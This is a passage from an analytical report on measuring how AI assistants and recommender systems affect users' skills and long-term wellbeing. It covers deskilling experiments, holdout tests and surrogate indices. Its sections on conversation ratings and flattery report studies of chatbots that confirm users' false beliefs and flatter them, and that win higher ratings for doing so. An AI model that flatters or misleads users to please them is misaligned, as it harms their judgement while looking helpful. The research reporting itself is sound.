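Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers who were learning Trio, a library of ready-made code for Python. All had at least a year's experience with Python, and none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a random half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

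The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and the difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code. A summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, though its chart shows about 65% for the group without. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average. But everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

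Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
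| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People who asked only about concepts did about as well as the control group and took only a few minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything. Asking for explanations may protect learning, but the groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Better programmers may ask more questions and also do better on quizzes. To test whether asking for explanations helps, researchers would need to assign people at random to different ways of using the assistant.

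In one of the pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the next pilot, after stricter warnings. If a tool lowers people's scores by 10 points and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it, the control group's average falls by 2.5 points and the measured loss is only 7.5. Shen and Tamkin moved the main study to another platform, where they could check screen recordings.

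AI can also leave people knowing more. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. Students who had used AI scored higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Without the second test, both ways of using AI would have looked useful. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, which probably helps on a test about the topic. A test of unaided essay writing might have had a different result.

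### Doctors who already had the skill

The pupils and programmers were learning something new, so these experiments don't show whether people lose a skill they already have. Studies of AI software for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, come closer to testing that. The software marks possible polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, while the doctor looks at the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of polyp, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage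 points.

A drop that large would matter for patients, but the study had no control group. The doctors may have examined lower-risk patients without AI in the later period, or detection may have varied with the season. The doctors also kept using AI for other examinations, so the study measured their unaided work between uses of AI, not after they had stopped using it.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) removed the AI software. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

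| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the software caused neither learning nor loss of skill. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found almost no change between the first and last phases. Without that adjustment, the less experienced doctors seem to have kept more than half of their improvement, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, so there were more polyps to find.

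That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. For the experienced doctors, the interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had on average about 17 months between the first and last phases, and we would expect them to improve with that much practice. If similar doctors without AI improved over that time, the lack of change would mean that the software kept its users from improving. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations after the software was removed. The Polish and Norwegian results are compatible with each other, and with either a moderate loss of skill or none. A trial that randomly chose which doctors got the software first could separate its effect from that of ordinary experience.

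### What carries over to recommenders

The method works for any recommender, but the effects would probably differ in size from these. A chatbot that writes the code does the whole task, whereas a ranked list leaves the user to choose. With a recommender, the skills at risk are finding options, comparing them and knowing what one likes. The colonoscopy software is more like a recommender than the chatbots are, because it draws attention to a few places and leaves the decision to the doctor. Just as a doctor may stop looking carefully at the rest of the screen, a job seeker may stop looking beyond the ten vacancies on her list.

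The large experiments at Netflix and on the Swedish job board measured what people did while the recommendations were running. Neither tested how well people choose or search once recommendations stop, and Netflix's researchers treat a larger share of plays from recommendations as a success. The Behavioural Insights Team did test people without its chatbot, but only a few minutes after taking it away.

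Suppose a job site gives 1,000 job seekers personal suggestions for eight weeks, while 1,000 others have only an ordinary search page. Everyone then has half an hour to look for suitable vacancies using only the search page. Career advisers, who don't know which group each person was in, judge the vacancies each person finds. The averages below are invented.

| After the suggestions stop | Had suggestions | Search page only |
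|---|---|---|
| Vacancies opened | 40 | 25 |
| Suitable vacancies found | 4 | 6 |
| Kinds of work among the suitable vacancies | 3 | 2 |

People who had suggestions explore more, but only one in ten of the vacancies they open is suitable, compared with about one in four for people who had none. If the site measured only exploration, the suggestions would seem to have made people more adventurous, when they may have made them worse at searching. But people who had suggestions also find a wider range of suitable work, perhaps because the suggestions introduced them to new occupations. A recommender can improve one skill and weaken another, so the test should score each skill separately.

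The site also needs to test people who have already found a job. If the suggestions helped the best searchers into work first, the people still looking would do worse on the test even if nobody had lost any skill. Paying everyone to take the test would reduce this problem.

For films, researchers could stop recommendations for a random group of viewers and ask them over the next month what they watched and whether they were glad they watched it.

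### Whether users notice

People can be wrong about whether a tool has taught them anything, though asking them is much easier than running a withdrawal test. In the Turkish experiment, pupils with GPT Base did worse in the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less, and pupils with GPT Tutor thought they had done better when they hadn't. The programmers judged their learning more accurately, since those without AI said they had learned more, and they had. An evaluator therefore can't know when to trust self-reports without also running the test.

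Ratings of conversations have a similar weakness. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are inaccurate, or if her value judgements or actions don't fit her own values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. This potential exists, for example, when an assistant confirms a user's belief in a plot against her or writes every message she sends to a partner.

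Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two severe forms were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. These last two figures are probably too low, because people don't always come back to tell the assistant what happened.

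The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs up, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made a judgement or acted against her own values | Lower |

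The pattern makes sense because people who regret sending a message the assistant wrote know that something went wrong, while people who have come to believe something false don't know it and so are pleased. Many of the conversations in the last row include expressions of regret. Ratings can therefore help identify harm that users recognise, but users may give high ratings to conversations that harmed them without their noticing.

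These comparisons don't show that the harmful parts of a conversation caused the higher ratings, since people chose which conversations to rate and may have liked other things about them. The classifications are also rough. The main model was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a rating of "mild" counts as agreeing with a rating of "moderate". The study also doesn't measure lost ability. Sharma, McCain and colleagues say their definition concerns what happens in a situation, not a person's capacities.

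High ratings could still do harm if developers train assistants on them. The researchers tested this with a preference model, software trained on human judgements to score answers by how much people would prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts likely to bring out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers overall, so on these prompts the model neither noticeably worsened the problem nor corrected it.

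### Flattery and the wish to come back

Experiments can show more directly whether people prefer advice that serves them badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, AI models' tendency to agree with and flatter their users. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot.

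Participants who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

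However, the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. "Dependence" in the paper's title refers to wanting to use the chatbot again, but people also want to reuse tools that make them more capable.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 people either had regular conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or had no chatbot. People found the flattering chatbot more helpful and felt better after using it. By the end, those who used it were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they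 spent about as much time with others.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% picked the flattering one as the one they most wanted to continue with. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

The difference in satisfaction is small, and it concerns only how people felt. A withdrawal test could measure what they could do. After the three weeks, the researchers could ask everyone to work through a new disagreement without AI and have independent judges rate how well each person understood the other side.

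### Questionnaires about dependence

Researchers could use a questionnaire to ask people whether they feel anxious without an assistant or find it hard to decide anything alone. Sharma, McCain and colleagues rated conversations for this kind of dependence, counting habitual checking or discomfort without AI as mild, difficulty functioning without it as moderate, and inability to function as severe. One group of users asked the assistant whether to shower or eat first.

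These answers reveal distress, which matters in itself and which a skills test would miss. But they measure how much people feel they need a tool, which can differ from how much ability they have lost because of it.

| | Does as well without the tool as people who never had it | Does worse |
|---|---|---|
| Says she needs it | She may be anxious or short of time | She may be aware of a real loss |
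| Says she doesn't need it | She may just find it convenient | She may not have noticed the loss |

The pupils with GPT Base would probably be in the bottom right cell. Something other than the tool can also cause a high score. About a quarter of the Claude conversations with moderate or severe dependence came from people who had no working support from family, friends or professionals. They may have turned to the assistant because they had nobody else.

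Researchers could check whether a questionnaire measures lost ability by giving it to people in a withdrawal test with several versions of a tool. If the versions with the highest dependence scores also left people with the lowest unaided performance, the questionnaire would be useful as an early warning. Correlating individual users' scores with their test results would be less convincing, because people who were already weak at the task may both need the tool more and do worse without it.

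A simpler question is how well people expect to do on their own. Suppose teachers who have used the site predict a score of 65 without it and get 55, while the control group predicts 67 and gets 65. Both groups overestimate themselves, but the site's users do so by 8 points more. They are less likely than the control group to practise or ask for help.

### Hints instead of answers

The difference between GPT Base and GPT Tutor shows that a tool's design can prevent harm, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the design did it. GPT Tutor gave hints, so its users had to do more of the thinking, and it had the correct solutions, so they saw fewer mistakes. A fourth group, using a tool that had the correct solutions but didn't give hints, would have separated the two effects.

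Preventing harm is also easier than producing a gain. In an experiment with 148 students, *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2025) tested a tutor that commented on their mathematical proofs and a chatbot that answered questions. Homework improved, but exam results didn't change significantly. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a more favourable result from 334 university students, who had either a textbook alone, an AI tutor without restrictions, or an AI tutor that became available only after they had read by themselves.

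*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which a purpose-built physics tutor led to larger immediate gains than active-learning classes. The Turkish pupils with GPT Tutor only matched pupils who had practised with books. The subjects, students and comparison groups all differ, so we can't tell from these results which kind of tutor is better.

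A recommender can also give hints. The teachers' site could prompt the teacher for what the pupils got wrong, explain how to tell forgetting from confusion, and let the teacher choose a module before showing its recommendation. A withdrawal test could compare this version with the usual one.

| Version | Score with the site | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Names the best module | 80 | 55 |
| Gives hints first | 72 | 68 |
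| No site | 65 | 65 |

Which version is better depends on how often a teacher has to make decisions without the site. If she makes a share u of her decisions without it, her average score is 80 − 25u with the usual version and 72 − 4u with hints, so the hints are better when u is above 8/21, or about 38%. A new teacher who has to make most of her decisions in the classroom should have the hints, while someone who only plans lessons at a desk, with the site open, may do better with the usual version. Teachers might still rate the usual version higher, because it takes less effort and they can't see the score they would have had without it.

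## Which measures can a working system use from week to week?

The teachers' site ranks modules every day, and its staff have to decide within weeks whether to keep a change. Pupils' test results and tests of what teachers can do without the site come much later, and such tests cover few teachers.

Large platforms have the same problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months. The experts agreed that the results platforms care about most take too long to measure in these experiments. Operators therefore survey some users and predict everyone else's answers, withhold a new feature from some users for months, or estimate long-term results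 from early signals.

### Asking a few users and predicting the rest

The short-video company Kuaishou asks some viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that people click on it less than 2% of the time. That is at most about one answer for every 10,000 views, so a model has to predict the rest.

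Meta does something similar for Facebook Reels, as described in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). A survey asks people to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta then trains a small model to predict the rating from the main ranking model's predictions, such as likes and watch time, and from some added features. The ranking modestly boosts videos with a high predicted rating and demotes those with a low one.

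When Meta's older rules identified a video as matching someone's interests, they were right 48.3% of the time. The new model was right 63.2% of the time, so more than a third of the matches it identified were still wrong. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. This is better evidence than a rise in clicks. But the new ranking targeted the survey question itself, so the better ratings don't show that people benefited in other ways.

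The choice of question matters. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions, each with roughly 60,000 to 76,000 answers. Knowing whether people expected to return for similar posts raised the accuracy of next-day return predictions from 78% to 83%, while knowing whether they thought the video was worth their time left it at 78%. The first question is therefore useful for predicting retention, but an operator that asks only that question gets a second measure of retention and doesn't learn whether people thought the video was worth watching.

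Surveys also mislead when satisfied people are more likely to answer. Suppose 600 of 1,000 viewers are satisfied and 2% of them reply, while 1% of the 400 dissatisfied viewers do. The site gets 12 satisfied answers and 4 dissatisfied ones, so satisfaction appears to be 75% when it is 60%. A model trained on these answers will overestimate satisfaction too. Bakhshi and colleagues give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom reply, based on their age, region and activity. This corrects for differences in those characteristics, but not for dissatisfied people replying less often than satisfied people of the same age, region and activity.

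When the question appears can also exclude people. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, which leaves out most videos that people reject at once. Bakhshi and colleagues included skipped videos. Such gaps matter more when researchers treat the answers as the truth. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) does this when it uses Kuaishou's questionnaire to estimate how far behavioural signals mislead.

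### Keeping some users off a feature

An operator can withhold a new feature from a random group for several months and compare this group with everyone else. This comparison requires no predictions and can detect effects that grow or fade. At Pinterest, for example, notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. When Facebook began sending only the more relevant notifications, people spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they were spending more time there than the comparison group.

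Participants in the workshop said that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half its long-run effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size at a steady rate, then

share of the long-run effect visible after t months = 1 − (1/2)ᵗ.

A two-week test would show about 28% of the effect, and a three-month test would show 88%. A small test that ran for only two weeks could easily miss it.

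Short tests usually get the direction of an effect right. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. They say reversals mostly involve content quality, pricing, and games that charge players so heavily that they leave. Facebook's experiment with fewer quality penalties was one such reversal, looking good after a month but bad after two years.

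This is reassuring for an operator that wants to predict retention, but the early and late results in such comparisons are usually versions of the same business measure. A 95% match doesn't mean that a two-week rise in modules opened will lead to better lessons, and two months is also a short time.

Long comparisons also have practical weaknesses. Engineers keep changing the feature, so the result describes a series of versions rather than the final one. Companies tend to stop experiments with very good or very bad early results, which leaves little long-term evidence about large effects. Short experiments include too large a share of the most active users, since someone who doesn't visit during the test can't take part. The teachers' site could avoid this problem by assigning every registered teacher at the start and counting all of them at the end.

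### Estimating a late result from early signals

Suppose the site wants to know in October how a new feature will affect pupils' test scores in June. It has records from earlier years of how many quizzes teachers ran in their first six weeks and how their classes did in June. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine such records with a short experiment:

index = expected late outcome, given the early signals and the person's background

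predicted effect = average index with the feature − average index without it.

In the simplest case, one multiplies the feature's effect on each early signal by that signal's weight in the old records and adds up the results. For example, if one more quiz a week went with 2 extra points in June and one more finished module went with 0.1, a feature that adds half a quiz a week and two modules would have a predicted effect of 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 points.

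Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme that ran in four parts of California. They set aside the long-term results for one area, Riverside, and estimated them using records from the other three. Estimates based on the first six quarters of data came close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller.

The method needs three assumptions:

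- **Unconfoundedness.** In the experiment, people with and without the feature are otherwise comparable, which random assignment ensures.
- **Surrogacy.** The feature affects the late outcome only through the early signals. Among people with the same signals and background, those with the feature do no better or worse in the end.
- **Comparability.** A given set of signals predicts the same late outcome in the old records as in the experiment.

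The school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues illustrates how surrogacy can fail. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 42.1 in practice, compared with 28.4 for the control group. Suppose that in earlier classes each extra practice point went with half a point more in the exam. The index would predict

0.5 × (42.1 − 28.4) = +6.9 points.

In fact the chatbot lowered exam scores by 5.4 points. The half-point weight is invented, but any positive weight would have wrongly predicted a gain. Pupils in earlier classes had earned their practice points by working through the problems, whereas many pupils with the chatbot seem to have copied answers, so practice scores didn't capture the chatbot's effect on learning. A short quiz without the chatbot would have captured it. When a tool does part of the task, at least one early signal should therefore come from work done without the tool.

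Estimates based on the old records can also be wrong if keen teachers run more quizzes, because the index will count the effect of the teachers' keenness as an effect of the quizzes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this can cause overestimates even when the feature's whole effect passes through the early signals. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on ordinary records often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign.

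One remedy is to learn the weights from past experiments by checking whether changes that raised an early signal also improved the late outcome. This requires at least as many long experiments as there are signals, and few companies have enough. Chance also creates false patterns. If one group happens to contain more keen teachers, its early and late results will both look good even if the feature did nothing. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment in two, then taking the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other.

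Some indices have worked well in business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a field test in which, after the first month, an index's estimates were indistinguishable from the actual effect on 18-month revenue. A policy optimized directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not perform detectably better than the company's existing policy. This index predicted revenue, so an index for pupils' learning would need its own test.

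Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched real long-term results. Most workshop participants thought an index works only for similar experiments, so one built from notification experiments could badly mislead a team that changes the ranking. They also found that a short-run version of the late outcome is often hard to beat. For the teachers' site, that would be a ten-minute test for pupils after six weeks.

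### What happens when a team optimises a proxy

A proxy tends to become less reliable once a team uses it to choose changes, because raising the proxy is often easier than improving what it stands for. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60. If the company then sent notifications every seven days, activity on day 7 would rise but would no longer predict activity on day 60.

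A proxy can get worse even if nobody games it on purpose. Suppose each change to the teachers' site affects the proxy in two ways. One part is a real benefit to pupils, and the other is an empty gain, for instance from reminders that make teachers report more quizzes without running any. If the two parts vary independently around zero and are normally distributed, the formula for shrinking star ratings applies here too:

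real share of a gain = variance of real benefits / (variance of real benefits + variance of empty gains).

At first the two variances might be equal, so a change that raises the proxy by 10 points brings 5 points of real benefit. After a year the team has made the obvious improvements, and the standard deviation of new ideas' real benefits has halved. Their variance is then a quarter of what it was, so the real share of any gain in the proxy falls to 0.25/1.25, or 20%. A 10-point rise now brings only 2 points of real benefit, and could bring a loss if the reminders also annoy teachers.

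Exposure bias can also build up as a recommender keeps learning from responses to its own lists. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (2026), simulated this loop for eight algorithms on four datasets of films, music and shopping. In each of 50 rounds, every simulated user got 30 recommendations, picked one at random and rated it about 4. The algorithms then learned from the new ratings. With almost every algorithm, recommendations became concentrated on fewer items, and popular items gained more than their share. Because users picked at random from their lists, the narrowing came from the algorithms.

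Holzleitner and colleagues also tried two ways of re-ranking lists to give less popular items more exposure. On the larger film dataset, the benefits lasted for all 50 rounds only when the re-ranking was strong, and on one sparse dataset they were often small. Real users choose less randomly than simulated ones and can leave, so an operator can't use the simulation to predict how fast their own system's recommendations will narrow. The simulation is still a reason to track how much of the catalogue people see, since a small weekly decline is easy to overlook.

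### What operators say they measure

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as evidence of usefulness. OpenAI admitted that an earlier update had made the model too agreeable, and said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

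The figures OpenAI has published since then mostly measure the amount of use. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users. These figures could reflect people getting things done, but also habit or the need for several attempts. OpenAI could support its stated aim by asking a random sample of users a week later whether they had done what they came for, and publishing the answers and the response rate.

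Netflix says it looks at quality as well as hours watched. Its *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that the company's "primary internal quality metric" had reached a record high. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Netflix CEO Greg Peters About Engagement and Warner Bros*, Peters said that the value of viewing is hard to capture in a form that helps run the business, and that Netflix had made incremental progress.

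Viewing hours don't fully measure even what benefits Netflix. The company expects live programmes to make up only about 1% of viewing hours in 2026, yet live events accounted for six of its ten biggest sign-up days in five years (*Q2 26 Shareholder Letter*, 2026). Netflix publishes viewing figures in reports such as *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026), but is now cutting back its public reporting on engagement, according to Subscription Insider's *Netflix Cuts Engagement Reporting as Q2 Revenue Rises 13%*.

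| Operator | What it says | What it has published |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It cares whether people do what they came for, and whether they return | Growth in users, messages and kinds of task |
| Netflix | It measures the quality of viewing as well as the hours, and quality is at a record high | Viewing figures |
| Meta | Reels now match people's interests better | The survey question, the model's accuracy and the change in ratings |

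Meta's claim is the easiest of the three to assess because Meta published the question it asked and the size of the change. Outsiders still depend on Meta for the answers. Researchers could check any of these claims independently by recruiting their own panel of users, as Milli and colleagues did for Twitter.

### A scorecard for the teachers' site

*Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, by Bauer, Said and Zangerle, reports on a 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, where a working group proposed ways to study the long-term impact of recommenders. Operators would survey a few hundred users and predict how the rest would answer, then regularly compare their proxy measures with the long-term goal. They would also track people who leave and check whether a change that helps users on average hurts a minority. For education, the group suggested testing whether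 recommendations in one course help students in a later course that builds on it.

The group also wanted researchers to keep their measures the same throughout a long study, because changing a question makes it hard to tell whether people have changed. An operator can still replace ranking proxies that have stopped working if it keeps a separate set of measures fixed and never uses them to rank items. For expensive studies, the group recommended registered reports, in which other researchers review the design before the study begins. That would make it harder to switch to a more favorable measure halfway through.

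The teachers' site could apply these ideas to a new button that writes a lesson plan around the recommended technique. It would give the button to a random group of teachers for a term and compare them with an equally large group without it. The scorecard has one measure for each step from recommendation to unaided performance. All the numbers are invented, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| Link | Measure | How often | What should stop the launch | With the button, compared with without |
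|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | Number of modules that appear on at least 50 teachers' screens | Weekly | A fall of more than 10% | 610 against 620 |
| Opened | Share of recommended modules that teachers open | Daily | Nothing by itself | 14% against 10% |
| Acted on | Share of teachers who say, three weeks later, that they used the technique | Weekly, added up over ten weeks | The range includes a fall of more than 3 percentage points | 19% against 15% (+1.7 to +6.3 points) |
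| Outcome | Pupils' average score on the same test | Every term | The range includes a loss of more than 2 points | +0.3 points (−1.0 to +1.6) |
| Able to do it without the site | Teachers' score when they choose techniques for described classes, with the site switched off | Every term | The range includes a loss of more than 5 points | −8 points (−12 to −4) |

The site should look for a fault if openings fall suddenly, but it shouldn't count a rise in the button's favour. The last three rules require the site to rule out a serious loss. If they only required it to find no statistically significant loss, a test with very few teachers would nearly always pass.

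The site has to combine its weekly surveys because one week has too few replies to measure the difference between the groups precisely. With 200 replies from each group and about 15% of teachers using the technique, that difference has a margin of error of 7 percentage points. Combining ten weeks reduces it to about 2 points. The site should also send an observer to a few lessons to check what teachers report. To avoid tiring teachers, it could ask a single question on each topic and rotate its surveys, as the news service POPROX does (*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, 2025).

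The site could release small changes, such as a new order for the home page, after a few weeks rather than waiting for a term, if results on the first three measures look sound. It would keep a random 5% of teachers on the old version for a year, in case many small changes together cause harm. It should hold back changes that mean the site does part of a teacher's thinking until it has results on the last two measures.

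The lesson-plan button is a change of that kind. Teachers open more modules and use more techniques, and their pupils do about as well as before. But the teachers have become clearly worse at choosing techniques for themselves, so the site shouldn't launch the button in this form. It could instead spend another term testing a version that prompts the teacher to choose a technique and outline the lesson before the button writes anything.
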